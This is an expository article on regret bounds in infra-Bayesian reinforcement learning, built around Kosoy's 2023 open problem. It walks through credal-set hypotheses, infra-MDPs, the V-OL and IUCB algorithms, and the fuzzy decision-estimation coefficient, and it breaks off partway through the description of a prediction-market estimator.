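# Regret bounds for infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning: Vanessa Kosoy's open problem and its status in 2026

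## The question Kosoy posed in April 2023

Infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning is a branch of learning theory about agents that learn by acting and can only partly describe their environment. Where a conventional Bayesian agent gives every event a definite probability, an infra-Bayesian agent works with sets of probability distributions and picks the action that does best under the worst distribution in the set. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematics faculty of the Technion, developed the framework with Alexander Appel. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduced it as a change to Bayesian decision theory for two difficult cases: an environment whose exact form the agent cannot consider, and an environment that can simulate the agent and reward or punish it for what it is going to do.

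In April 2023 Kosoy published *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a long list of open research directions. Direction 3 concerns regret bounds, which are proven limits on how much reward an agent loses while learning. Kosoy already had an analysis for one-step choices and wanted one for reinforcement learning, where an action also changes the situation the agent faces next.

### Regret and realizability

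The simplest setting for regret is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. On each round an agent pulls one of several arms and receives a reward. Each arm has its own distribution of rewards, the same on every round, and the agent starts out ignorant of all of them. Pulls spent on poor arms cost reward, but an agent that settles early may never discover the best arm. Regret puts a number on the cost. Over T rounds,

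regret = T × (mean reward of the best arm) − E[total reward the agent collects].

A regret bound is an upper limit on regret that holds for every environment in some class. Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which contains the one-step analysis, begins with a standard example, the UCB ("upper confidence bound") algorithm. UCB gives each arm a score equal to its average reward so far plus 2√(ln T / n), where n is the number of times the agent has pulled it, and pulls the arm with the highest score. The added term makes the score a deliberately optimistic estimate of the arm's reward. The agent is already doing well if the estimate is right, and if it is wrong, the agent learns something that lowers it, which can happen only a limited number of times.

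With K arms and rewards between −1 and 1, the regret of UCB is at most 8√(K T ln T) + 3K. For ten arms, this bound is about 94,000 after a million rounds, or 0.094 a round, and falls to about 0.011 a round after a hundred million. No algorithm can guarantee a fundamentally slower growth rate, since for every policy some environment forces a regret of at least √(KT)/10. An agent has learned, in a precise sense, if its regret grows more slowly than T, because its average shortfall then goes to zero. Regret that grows in proportion to T leaves a permanent average shortfall.

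The UCB guarantee depends on each arm having one unchanging distribution. Reinforcement learning theory usually makes a similar assumption, called realizability, that the agent's class of hypotheses contains an exact description of the environment. Kosoy thinks this is hopeless for an agent in the real world, for two reasons.

One is that the world is far more complex than the agent. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she argues that an agent can only use hypotheses for which it can work out a nearly optimal plan. These are usually hypotheses it has the computing power to simulate, so the true hypothesis won't be among them. Appel and Kosoy (2025) make the same point about states in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, where they argue that an exact description of the physical world as a system moving from state to state would need an astronomical number of states.

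The other reason is that the world contains other agents. If Alice and Bob model each other exactly, Alice has to simulate Bob simulating Alice, and never finishes. Game theorists call this the "grain of truth" problem. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein got around it by giving agents access to an idealized device called a reflective oracle. But many such oracles exist, and all the agents must use the same one. Kosoy objects that this requires someone to coordinate the agents' designs in advance.

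One less drastic repair is to accept a regret bound with an extra term proportional to time multiplied by the distance between the environment and the nearest hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy reply that such results typically need the hypothesis to be a good approximation everywhere, whereas realistic approximations tend to be good in some regions and useless in others. For example, a physicist's model of a billiard table doesn't cover the player who leans on it. Appel and Kosoy want a hypothesis that can make definite predictions about the balls without making any about the player.

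Kosoy is motivated by AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals people intend. She wants a theory of agents in which one could prove a design aligned under stated assumptions, much as cryptographers prove a protocol secure. Regret bounds matter because one can work out from them how much data an agent needs. If a design relies on an AI learning human values, someone has to check that it could learn them in a practical length of time. The learning-theory question can also be studied without accepting the larger alignment programme.

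### Hypotheses that leave things open

A credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions, can represent a hypothesis that leaves some probabilities unspecified. Kosoy illustrates it with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Suppose a bet pays 100 dollars if the next ball is red, and the credal set lets the probability of red lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. In the worst case, the expected value of this bet is 30 dollars, and so is that of the opposite bet, on black. No single probability could give both values, because they would then have to add up to 100 dollars. Yet people do tend to price both bets below the same bets on an urn they know to be half red and half black. Requiring the set to be closed and convex loses no generality, because adding mixtures and limit points does not change any worst-case expectation.

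A hypothesis H assigns a credal set H(a) to each action a. The environment produces the observations and may respond to the entire history of the interaction. The hypothesis is true if, after every history and for every action, the environment draws the observation from some distribution in H(a), which may be different each time. Several hypotheses can therefore be true at once, such as one with large credal sets and another with smaller ones.

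If r(a, o) is the reward for action a and observation o, the reward that action a guarantees under H is

g(H, a) = min over μ in H(a) of E[r(a, o)], with o drawn from μ.

The maximin value of H is the best such guarantee:

V(H) = max over a of g(H, a).

One can read the definition as a game in which the agent picks an action, and then an adversary picks the worst distribution for the agent that H allows. The adversary is called nature, or "Murphy" in Kosoy's more informal writing. Kosoy describes it as a mathematical stand-in for caution about uncertainty that the agent cannot quantify.

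Infra-Bayesian regret measures the agent against this value:

regret(H, T) = max over environments consistent with H of ( T × V(H) − E[total reward over T rounds] ).

The task is to find one algorithm that keeps regret low for every H in the class without being given information about which hypotheses are true. When every credal set contains a single distribution, the formula reduces to ordinary bandit regret.

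The maximin benchmark is less demanding than the usual one in adversarial settings, which compares the agent with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid the usual benchmark because Yi Tian and colleagues, in their 2020 work on unknown Markov games, found a family of problems where regret against it must grow exponentially with the length of the task. That result does not apply to regret against the maximin benchmark.

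### Adding states

In everything so far a decision has no lasting consequences. The standard model with consequences is the Markov decision process, or MDP: a set of states, and a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and action. An infra-MDP changes one thing, the type of the rule. It consists of

- a set of states S with a starting state s₀,
- a set of actions A,
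- a transition rule P that assigns to each state s and action a a credal set P(s, a) over next states,
- a reward function.

The agent sees the state. At every step, nature chooses a distribution from the set P(s, a). The set depends only on the current state and action, but nature's choice from it can depend arbitrarily on the whole history.

An infra-POMDP ("PO" for partially observable) adds a set of observations O and a map B from S to O, so that in state s the agent sees only B(s). The infra-POMDP also replaces the known starting state with an initial credal set Θ₀ over S, from which nature picks the distribution of the first state. This definition covers noisy sensors too, because the sensor reading can be made part of the state. These definitions follow the tutorial *Crisp Supra Decision Processes*, which uses "supra-" where Kosoy's list has "infra-" because it counts losses instead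 of rewards. In the wider literature, infra-MDPs are called robust MDPs.

The tutorial also gives a construction that connects this to realizability. It starts with an ordinary MDP that has far too many states to handle and merges them into a few groups. For each group and action, it collects the transition distributions of all the states in the group, rewrites them as distributions over groups, and adds all mixtures of them. The result is a small infra-MDP that correctly describes the large MDP. For example, if the merged state "Good" covers two situations that the agent cannot tell apart, and an action succeeds with probability 0.6 in one and 0.9 in the other, the small model gives the interval from 0.6 to 0.9 for that action's probability of success. If an agent can guarantee some reward in the small model, it can also guarantee that reward in the large one.

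### A two-step example

As an example, an infra-MDP has two states, Good and Bad. Each episode starts in Good and lasts two steps. Arriving in Good gives a reward of 1, and arriving in Bad gives a reward of 0. From Good, the action "careful" leads to Good with a probability in [0.6, 0.9], and the action "bold" leads to Good with a probability in [0.4, 1.0]. From Bad, either action leads to Good with probability 0.5.

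One finds the maximin value by working backwards. With one step left, the agent in Good can guarantee 0.6 by being careful and only 0.4 by being bold; in Bad it expects 0.5. At the first step, then, reaching Good is worth 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 and reaching Bad 0.5, so nature will make Good as unlikely as the hypothesis permits. Careful guarantees 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.16. The same sum for each plan gives:

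| Choice in Good, first step then second | Guaranteed reward per episode | Worst-case regret per episode |
|---|---|---|
| careful, careful | 1.16 | 0 |
| careful, bold | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| bold, careful | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| bold, bold | 0.86 | 0.30 |

The maximin value is 1.16. An agent that is always bold can fall short of it by 0.30 per episode, so its loss can grow linearly, reaching 300 after a thousand episodes.

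Suppose the class also contains a sharper hypothesis, on which careful succeeds with probability exactly 0.9 and bold is as uncertain as before. Its maximin value is 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.76. If careful does succeed with probability 0.9, both hypotheses are true. An agent that earned 1.16 an episode would then have no regret under the looser hypothesis but 0.60 an episode under the sharper one. The bound has to hold for every true hypothesis, so the one with the highest maximin value imposes the strictest requirement. Appel and Kosoy conclude more generally that an agent with low regret on the whole class will, on average, roughly match or beat the highest maximin value among the true hypotheses.

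Always being careful satisfies both of these hypotheses. If we add a third, under which bold never fails, the agent has to learn. The third hypothesis has a maximin value of 2, so if it is true, an agent that is always careful earns at most 1.76 and falls short by at least 0.24 in every episode. To find out whether it is true, the agent must try being bold, and under the first hypothesis it may lose 0.30 in each bold episode. Nature can make the search harder by letting bold succeed for a while and then stop. A regret bound for infra-MDPs limits the total reward the agent loses while finding out, against any nature that stays within a true hypothesis.

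### The wording of Direction 3

Direction 3 of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* has four parts, each a sentence or two long.

In Direction 3.1, Kosoy proposes "extending the results of IMAB to full-fledged IBRL", where IMAB is the bandit thesis and IBRL is infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. She adds that a result that generalizes the theorem of Tian and colleagues might be particularly interesting.

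Direction 3.2 is to find an infra-Bayesian analogue of the eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced for ordinary bandits. The eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence of choices in which each result could still surprise an agent that had seen all the earlier ones. It lets a regret bound depend on how hard a hypothesis class is to learn, even when the class is infinite and has no linear structure.

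Direction 3.3 is about how much computation learning takes in the bandit setting. A regret bound measures only lost reward, so an algorithm can meet it and still need an impractical amount of computation between actions.

Direction 3.4 is to study the bandit setting with "non-crisp infradistributions". "Crisp" is Kosoy's word for beliefs that a credal set can express. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series, presents contributions and supracontributions as the basic objects beyond the crisp case. It uses them to treat Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice. In Direction 5 of her list, which is closer to the present question, Kosoy shows how to rewrite the extra-term approach to missing hypotheses as infra-Bayesian learning. That approach penalizes the agent for its distance from the truth, and rewriting it requires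 non-crisp beliefs.

Kosoy doesn't state a conjecture, name a growth rate, fix a class of hypotheses, or define "full-fledged". The natural formal reading of that term is infra-MDPs and infra-POMDPs, which her other writing supports. In the post *Linear Infra-Bayesian Bandits*, she calls bandits the "stateless" case and says the result of Tian and colleagues essentially deals with episodic infra-MDPs. Her thesis ends with the same next step, an MDP "transition kernel that takes values in credal sets instead of probability distributions". She also explains there that the bound in the existing result with states grows with the number of states and actions, and that she would prefer one that grows with some measure of dimension, as her bandit bound does. Her request to "subsume" the earlier theorem most plausibly means that she wants a single result that covers states and has a bound based on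 dimension.

The question should also be read as covering hidden states. According to *Crisp Supra Decision Processes*, every crisp hypothesis of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning can be represented as an infra-POMDP, but some cannot be represented as infra-MDPs, so a theory limited to visible states would leave those hypotheses out. The infra-POMDP representation does not readily yield a useful regret bound, because its states are pairs of a complete environment and a complete history, and a bound that grows with the number of states would be vacuous.

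### Traps

The question sets aside traps, which are irreversible mistakes, because they would make it impossible to guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps, T. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with an example from Marcus Hutter. In one environment, going left at the first step leads permanently to heaven and going right leads permanently to hell. In another, the directions are swapped. Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and hell gives 0. The agent can find out which environment it is in only by taking the first step, which it cannot undo. If it goes left with probability p, its regret is (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so no algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than T in both environments.

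Credal sets don't remove the impossibility, because each of the two environments is itself an infra-Bayesian hypothesis with one distribution in every credal set. The impossibility therefore holds for any class that contains both. One could replace them with a single hypothesis that leaves open which side is heaven, but regret would disappear only because it would be measured against that hypothesis's maximin value, which is 0, the lowest possible value.

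Theorists therefore exclude traps by assumption. They may require that the agent can get from any state to any other, or divide time into episodes that restart from the same state, as in the two-step example, where the agent's worst mistake loses it at most 2. Kosoy warns in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the first assumption is plainly false in the real world, where an agent can walk off a cliff, and that it is especially awkward when other agents are present, because they remember what has happened.

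Excluding traps doesn't make learning quick either. Her example is a lock with a password of n binary digits, which returns the agent to the start after every wrong attempt. Nothing is irreversible, and the description of the lock is only about n digits long. An agent that knows the password can open the lock in n steps, but one that doesn't needs on the order of 2ⁿ attempts. A bound that depends only on the length of the description and the time needed to get from one state to another must therefore be false. The example doesn't rule out a bound that grows with the number of states, because the lock has about 2ⁿ states.

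Kosoy's list has separate directions for traps. In one, an agent would start with actions it knows to be safe and use them to discover more safe actions. An answer to Direction 3 may assume there are no traps.

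## The first partial results, 2020 to 2024

A partial answer already existed when Kosoy posed her question. In *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) had proved a regret bound for tasks with states, provided the agent has finitely many actions. Kosoy's bandit analysis allows infinitely many actions but has no states.

### Games against an unseen opponent

A Markov game is a Markov decision process with a second player. At each step, both players see the state and act at the same time. Their actions determine the reward, which is between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of the next state. Play runs in episodes of H steps. The agent starts without knowing the rules, and it sees states and its own rewards but never the opponent's actions. The opponent may change its policy in any way between episodes.

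The opponent here represents nature. An infra-MDP becomes a Markov game if each opponent action is a complete response plan, which assigns to every agent action one distribution from the corresponding credal set. The game may then need a great many opponent actions, but the bound does not depend on their number. The settings still differ slightly, because in the formal model of Tian and colleagues the opponent's choices within an episode depend only on the step and the state, whereas nature in an infra-MDP can react to the full history.

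Without seeing the opponent's actions, the agent could not work out the rules even from unlimited data, so it cannot explore first and plan afterwards. The algorithm, V-OL, does without a model. For each step and state it stores an estimate of the reward still to come and a set of probabilities for choosing actions. On each visit to a state, the agent does the following:

1. It draws an action from the stored probabilities and observes the reward and the next state.
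2. It adds the reward to the estimate for the next state. This sum is the action's payoff.
3. It moves the estimate for the current state part of the way towards the payoff plus a bonus, which shrinks as visits accumulate.
4. It charges the action a loss of H minus the payoff, divided by the probability it had of choosing that action, and shifts probability away from actions with high average losses.

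In effect, each state at each step has its own bandit algorithm, which assumes nothing about where payoffs come from. The algorithm earns nearly as much as any fixed mixture of actions would have earned in that state. One such mixture is the maximin strategy, which guarantees the maximin value whatever the opponent does. Adding the bonus therefore keeps the estimates above the maximin values, so they are optimistic in the same sense as UCB's scores.

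Old payoffs may no longer reflect how the opponent plays, so V-OL gives recent visits more weight. A parameter G ≥ 1 sets how strongly. Over T episodes the regret is at most of order

√(G H⁵ S A T) + H T / G,

leaving out logarithms and a term that does not grow with T. Here S is the largest number of states at any one step and A the largest number of actions. With G = 1, the setting in an earlier algorithm that Yu Bai and colleagues designed for self-play, the second term is proportional to T and the bound is useless. A larger G shrinks that term but enlarges the first, because the estimates then rest on fewer observations. The best compromise, available once T is at least H³SA, gives

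regret of order H² (SA)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

To cut the average shortfall tenfold, the agent needs a thousand times as many episodes, whereas it would need a hundred times as many if regret grew as √T.

V-OL takes the numbers H, S, A and T as inputs but needs no description of the game. Its guarantee therefore applies to every game of that size that is consistent with the opponent's behaviour, as infra-Bayesian regret requires.

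The exponent 2/3 comes from estimates that lag behind the opponent. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, illustrate this with a two-step game. Suppose the agent's loss at the second step is 0 in each of the first 990,000 episodes and 1 in each of the last 10,000. A running average of that loss never rises above 0.01. Over the last 10,000 episodes, the agent therefore chooses its first step using estimated losses that total at most 100, while the true total is 10,000. Forgetting old episodes faster reduces the lag but makes the estimates noisier. For a close relative of V-OL with a fixed rate of forgetting, Liu and colleagues prove that worst-case regret is at least of order T^(2/3). They reach √T with a different algorithm, which is not computationally efficient.

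### The price of a stronger benchmark

An agent can have low regret against the maximin value and still score far below what it could have. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the maximin value is 0. An agent that plays at random averages 0 against an opponent that always plays rock, so it has no regret by this measure, although paper would have won every round. Regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight would count those missed wins.

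Tian and colleagues proved an exponential lower bound that rules out this stronger benchmark, the best policy in hindsight, when episodes are long. For any algorithm, there is a game with H steps per episode in which regret over T episodes is at least of order min(√(2^H T), T). Regret therefore grows in proportion to T until the number of episodes reaches about 2^H. The bound holds even for games with two states per step, two actions for the agent and four for the opponent.

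The proof uses a combination lock. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) gives a simple version. The adversary fixes a secret sequence of H actions. Each step has two states, and in every episode the adversary tosses a coin to decide which is good. From a good state, the next action in the secret sequence leads to the next good state, and any other action leads to bad states for the rest of the episode. Because of the coin tosses, the agent cannot tell good states from bad ones, so it never finds out how many of its actions were right. Its only evidence is the result at the end of the episode, which is slightly better on average if the whole sequence was correct. If there are two actions to choose from at each step, finding the secret sequence is a bandit problem with 2^H arms, which is more than a million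 for H = 20.

The maximin benchmark avoids this problem because the rules allow the opponent to choose a new random secret in every episode. Against that opponent, even an agent that knows the rules perfectly would open the lock only by luck, once in 2^H episodes on average. The lock therefore adds almost nothing to the maximin value, and an agent that never opens it has almost no regret. The problem remains for Kosoy's password lock, because the hypothesis itself fixes the password and the maximin value includes the reward for using it.

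Two papers from 2026 establish how much the stronger benchmark increases the best achievable regret. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, study MDPs in which an adversary picks new transition probabilities for every episode. They show that the best policy in hindsight must depend on the history, and that the best achievable regret against it is of order √((SA)^H T). Schlisselberg and colleagues find a rate of √(A^H S T) against policies that depend only on the current step and state, again with a matching lower bound.

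If we ignore constants and logarithms, then for a task with 40 steps, two states and two actions, the bound of Tian and colleagues falls below the trivial limit of 40 per episode after 256,000 episodes, while the bound against the best history-dependent policy takes nearly 10²¹ episodes to do so.

Schlisselberg and colleagues also show that if only some steps of the episode have adversarial transitions, regret is exponential in the number of those steps rather than in H. Regret is not exponential if the agent learns the full transition probabilities after each episode. The difficulty arises because an agent normally sees only where its own actions led.

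*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a compromise benchmark for regret: the maximin value of a reduced game in which the opponent may use in each state only the policies it actually used there. If the opponent never changes its policy, this equals regret against the best policy in hindsight, and the paper's algorithm achieves √T regret. The rate worsens as the opponent's behaviour becomes more varied, to at most T^(2/3). In infra-Bayesian terms, the reduced game resembles a very sharp, true hypothesis.

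Another objection to the best policy in hindsight is conceptual. The comparison assumes that the opponent would have behaved the same way whatever the agent did, which is wrong for an opponent that adapts. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) therefore uses policy regret, which compares the agent with the best fixed policy under the responses that policy would have provoked. To make those responses well defined, it assumes that the opponent reacts by a fixed rule to the agent's last few policies. Nature in an infra-MDP need not follow such a rule. The maximin value avoids the problem because it depends only on what the hypothesis allows nature to do.

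### Bandits with infinitely many arms

The bound of Tian and colleagues grows with the number of actions, so it gives no guarantee when actions form a continuum. Kosoy gives the example of a city that sets the durations of its traffic lights every day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is an unknown constant, but the split depends on the weather, the films and the lights, and nobody has a model of it. A hypothesis can specify the expected total and leave the split open.

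Kosoy's theorem covers hypotheses of this general form, each corresponding to a point θ in a space of Z dimensions. For every arm, θ determines W linear equations whose coefficients depend linearly on θ, and the credal set consists of all outcome distributions that satisfy them. The agent knows this general form but has to learn θ. After each pull it observes the whole outcome, such as the traffic on each road, not just the reward.

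A smaller example shows what there is to learn. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, 0, 1 and 2, and only outcome 2 pays, with a reward of 1. The probability distributions on three outcomes form a triangle. Its corners are the distributions that make one outcome certain, and its centre gives each outcome probability 1/3. Arms are angles x, hypotheses are angles θ, and the credal set of arm x is the line through the centre at angle x + θ. What an arm guarantees depends on how its line lies:

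| Angle between the line and the side joining corners 0 and 1 | Probability of outcome 2 along the line | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1/3 everywhere | 1/3 |
| about 19° | from 1/6 to 4/9 | 1/6 |
| 30° (through corner 0 or 1) | from 0 to 1/2 | 0 |
| 90° (through corner 2) | from 0 to 1 | 0 |

No arm guarantees more than 1/3, because every line contains the centre. The best arm is the one whose line runs parallel to the side joining corners 0 and 1. The arm whose line passes through corner 2 guarantees nothing, because nature could split the probability equally between outcomes 0 and 1 instead of making outcome 2 certain. Every other arm with an angle from 30° to 150° also guarantees nothing, and this range covers two thirds of the arms.

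To find the best arm, the agent must learn θ. If nature keeps choosing a distribution away from the centre, the observed frequencies give a second point on the line, and two points determine its angle. If nature always chooses the centre, the agent can't learn the angle, but it loses nothing by not knowing it because every arm then has an average reward of 1/3.

### How the IUCB algorithm works

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB ("imprecise UCB"), uses the same fact in general. It maintains a confidence set of hypotheses that the evidence has not ruled out, which at first contains all of them. It then repeats a cycle:

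1. From the confidence set, choose the hypothesis with the highest maximin value, and take the arm that is best under it.
2. Pull this one arm again and again, keeping the average of the outcomes.
3. After each pull, find the parameter values whose equations the average outcome satisfies exactly. Stop once √τ × d ≥ 2(Z + 1)η, where τ is the number of pulls in the cycle, d is the distance from those values to the farthest hypothesis in the confidence set, and η is a tolerance fixed in advance.
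4. Discard every hypothesis farther than η/√τ from those values, and start a new cycle.

Nature may choose a different distribution on every pull, but all its choices satisfy the same linear equations, so their average does too. The observed average differs from that average only by random noise, which shrinks like 1/√τ. A true hypothesis is therefore very likely to survive step 4.

The stopping rule makes the agent wait until it can shrink the confidence set by a factor of at least 2(Z + 1) in some direction. In Z dimensions this can happen only about Z² times, up to a logarithmic factor, before the set is too thin for the remaining errors to matter. A long cycle does little harm because if rewards fell well short of what the chosen hypothesis guarantees, the average outcome would soon violate the hypothesis's equations and the cycle would end. In the triangle example, the hypothesis predicts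 outcome 2 on a third of the pulls, so a lower frequency is evidence against it.

With finitely many outcomes, the regret of IUCB over T rounds is of order

Z² (1/sine + 1) R √(W T),

up to logarithms. For more general outcome spaces, Kosoy proves a bound with W^(5/6) in place of √W. The number of arms does not appear, since IUCB only ever pulls arms that are best under some hypothesis.

R measures how unevenly sensitive the equations are. With a single equation, R is the largest size of the coefficients over all arms and hypotheses, divided by the smallest. When R is large, a tiny change of arm can sharply rotate the credal set, so good arms may be very hard to find.

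The sine measures the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the set of possible distributions. In the triangle, each point on a line's extension beyond the edge has a distance to the triangle and a distance to the part of the line inside it. The sine is the smallest possible ratio of the first distance to the second. If the line leaves the triangle at a shallow angle, a point can satisfy the equations and be very close to the triangle, yet be far from every distribution that the hypothesis allows. Observations near such a point are hard to interpret, so the bound is weaker.

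For the triangle example, Z is 2, W is 1, R is about 1.15 and the sine is at least 1/3, so the expression is at most about 18√T. This leaves out large constants and logarithms. With them included, and with Kosoy's suggested settings, the guarantee stays above the trivial limit of T/3 until the agent has played billions of rounds. The theorem establishes a rate of growth but gives little indication of how quickly IUCB would learn in practice.

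### Which parameters are necessary

Kosoy shows that any algorithm's regret bound must depend in some way on Z, R and the sine. For Z, she uses a known lower bound of order Z√T for ordinary linear bandits, which are a special case of her setting. IUCB's regret bound grows as Z² in that case, although an older algorithm achieves Z.

For the sine, she constructs problems in D dimensions whose credal sets approach half-spaces, which are sets defined by a single inequality. As the sine shrinks, regret can reach order T^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is T^0.9 for D = 21. In any bound that multiplies √T by a function of 1/sine, that function must therefore grow at least roughly like the square root of 1/sine. The construction also shows why Kosoy requires equations, because with inequalities even a simple family of hypotheses may have no regret bound with a fixed exponent of T below 1.

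To show that the bound must depend on R, she uses an example in which the good arms are hidden in a very narrow range. If R is as large as T^(3/2), regret can grow in proportion to T, so in any bound that multiplies √T by a function of R, that function must grow at least like R^(1/3). She leaves open whether the dependence on W is necessary.

Regret can also grow much more slowly than √T. Suppose a false hypothesis predicts at least as much guaranteed reward as the true one, but its best arm is not in fact optimal. Kosoy defines the gap as the smallest distance, over all such cases, between the two hypotheses' credal sets for that arm. If the gap is positive, nature cannot mislead the agent without producing outcomes that refute the false hypothesis, and regret grows only like log T divided by the gap. In the triangle example the gap is zero, because all the credal sets share the centre,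 so only the √T bound applies.

### Why neither result contains the other

Kosoy calls her result and that of Tian and colleagues "incomparable". Hers has the better regret rate, √T rather than T^(2/3), and allows a continuum of arms, but its setting has no states.

The older theorem for single-state tasks is also not a special case of hers. In the two-step example, the action "careful" succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. When the only outcomes are success and failure, linear equations can either fix the probability of success exactly or leave it open. They cannot express this interval, so Kosoy's assumptions exclude the hypothesis even when nothing depends on states. The theorem of Tian and colleagues covers the hypothesis because it does not restrict the shape of the credal sets.

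## The general theorem of 2025 and its bound for episodic infra-MDPs

In April 2025 Appel and Kosoy released a theory that covers both earlier settings. The Conference on Learning Theory published it later that year. The theory allows every closed convex credal set, including intervals such as "between 0.6 and 0.9", and it handles tasks with states by turning them into one-step choices.

### An episode as a single choice

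Before each episode the agent picks a policy, which gives the probability of each action at every step and state. In the theory, this policy is one action and the resulting trajectory of states, actions and rewards is one observation. The policy's credal set contains every distribution over trajectories that nature could produce by choosing, at each step, from the sets the infra-MDP allows. Nature's choices may depend on everything that has happened so far, including earlier in the same episode.

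The drawback is the number of arms, since each deterministic policy counts as one. With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps there are 4⁵⁰ such policies, or about 10³⁰, so a bound that grew with the number of arms would be useless. But one policy's trajectory also carries information about every other policy that passes through the same states. A useful bound must therefore depend on what the arms reveal rather than on their number. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), which studies one-step problems of this kind, likewise assumes that the agent sees more than its reward.

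### The decision-estimation coefficient

In 2021, Dylan Foster, Sham Kakade, Jian Qian and Alexander Rakhlin introduced the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), a suitable measure for hypotheses with exact probabilities. An agent that has an estimate of its environment should choose actions that either earn nearly the best possible reward or help it tell hypotheses apart. The DEC measures how much reward the agent must still risk losing.

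To extend the DEC to credal sets, Appel and Kosoy first needed a suitable distance. They start from the Hellinger distance D between two distributions, where

D²(μ, ν) = 1 − Σ √(μ(o) ν(o)), summed over outcomes o.

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. The distance from one credal set Ψ to another, Φ, is then

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν).

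This distance is 0 exactly when Φ contains all of Ψ. It has to be one-sided because several hypotheses can be true at once. If an action succeeds with probability 0.9, then "between 0.6 and 0.9" and "exactly 0.9" are both true, and an estimate of 0.9 is at distance 0 from both. A symmetric distance would also count how far the rest of the interval lies from the estimate. No estimate could then be at distance 0 from both hypotheses, and the agent would keep registering an error that no observation could correct.

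Because H again stands for the length of an episode, M will stand for a hypothesis here and M̂ for the agent's estimate. As before, V(M) is the maximin value of M, and g(M̂, a) is the reward that the estimate predicts for action a. The fuzzy DEC is

DEC(ε, M̂) = min over p of max over w of E[V(M) − g(M̂, a)],

subject to E[D²(M̂(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε².

Here p is the agent's distribution over actions, and w gives the hypotheses weights that add up to at most 1. Both averages use these probabilities and weights. DEC(ε), written without an estimate, is the largest value of the DEC over all possible estimates.

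The weights make the coefficient "fuzzy". An earlier version counted only hypotheses within distance ε of the estimate, and Appel and Kosoy could not derive any guarantee from it for hypotheses farther away. In the fuzzy version, a hypothesis at an average squared distance of 2ε² can still have weight 1/2, so half of the agent's shortfall against it counts.

For example, suppose a safe action always pays 0.5 and a risky one pays 1 or 0. Under one hypothesis, the risky action pays 1 with probability at least 0.3, so the maximin value is 0.5. Under another, that probability is at least 0.9, so the maximin value is 0.9. The agent currently estimates the probability at 0.4, which is consistent with the first hypothesis and lies at a squared distance of about 0.155 from the second.

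An agent that always plays safe learns nothing and falls 0.4 short if the second hypothesis is true. If it takes the risky action with probability p, it gives up 0.1p according to its estimate, but the second hypothesis can now have a weight of at most ε²/(0.155p). The reward at risk is

0.1p + 0.4 ε²/(0.155p).

For small ε, this reaches its minimum of about 1.02ε when p is about 5.1ε. With ε = 0.0038, the agent takes the risky action in about 2% of rounds.

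### From estimates to decisions

The algorithm, E2D ("Estimations to Decisions"), is also an adaptation of earlier work by Foster and his co-authors. It needs a separate estimator, and in each round it does the following:

1. It obtains an estimate M̂ from the estimator, based on the history so far.
2. Among the hypotheses it has not discarded, it finds the distribution p that achieves the minimum in the fuzzy DEC.
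3. It draws an action from p and passes the outcome to the estimator.
4. It discards each hypothesis whose squared distances from the successive estimates, averaged over the action probabilities, add up to more than β.

The number β limits the estimator's inaccuracy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distances from the estimates to any given true hypothesis add up to at most β over T rounds. A second number, α, limits over-optimism, which is the total amount by which the estimated rewards exceed the true expected rewards. With ε = √(β/T), Appel and Kosoy prove that

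regret ≤ 2T × DEC(ε) + α + 2Tδ.

The proof splits each round's shortfall into two parts. The first is the estimated reward minus the true expected reward, which totals at most α over all rounds. The second is V(M) minus the estimated reward, where M is a true hypothesis. If M lies at an average squared distance d² from the estimate, the second part is at most (1 + d²/ε²) × DEC(ε), because M can have weight ε²/d² whenever d exceeds ε. The values of d² add up to at most β, which equals Tε², so the second part totals at most 2T × DEC(ε) over all rounds. The last term, 2Tδ, accounts for the small chance that one of the estimator's two guarantees fails.

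α needs separate treatment because accuracy does not rule out lasting over-optimism with credal sets, although it would with exact probabilities. Appel and Kosoy give the example of an arm that pays at least 0.7 according to a true hypothesis and always pays 0.8. An estimator that keeps predicting 0.9 never contradicts the hypothesis, but it overstates the reward by 0.1 every round, which adds up to 100,000 over a million rounds.

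### The estimator as a prediction market

An estimator must therefore keep both β and α small. Appel and Kosoy build one for finite hypothesis classes by simulating a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor. Another bettor, called the pessimist, bets that rewards will be lower than the market predicts. The pessimist starts with about half the total wealth, and the hypothesis bettors share the other half equally. One more bettor, with a negligible stake, prevents division by zero.

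The market's odds are the agent's estimate. After an outcome o, the algorithm multiplies the wealth of each hypothesis bettor by

√(μ(o) / M̂(o)) + D²,

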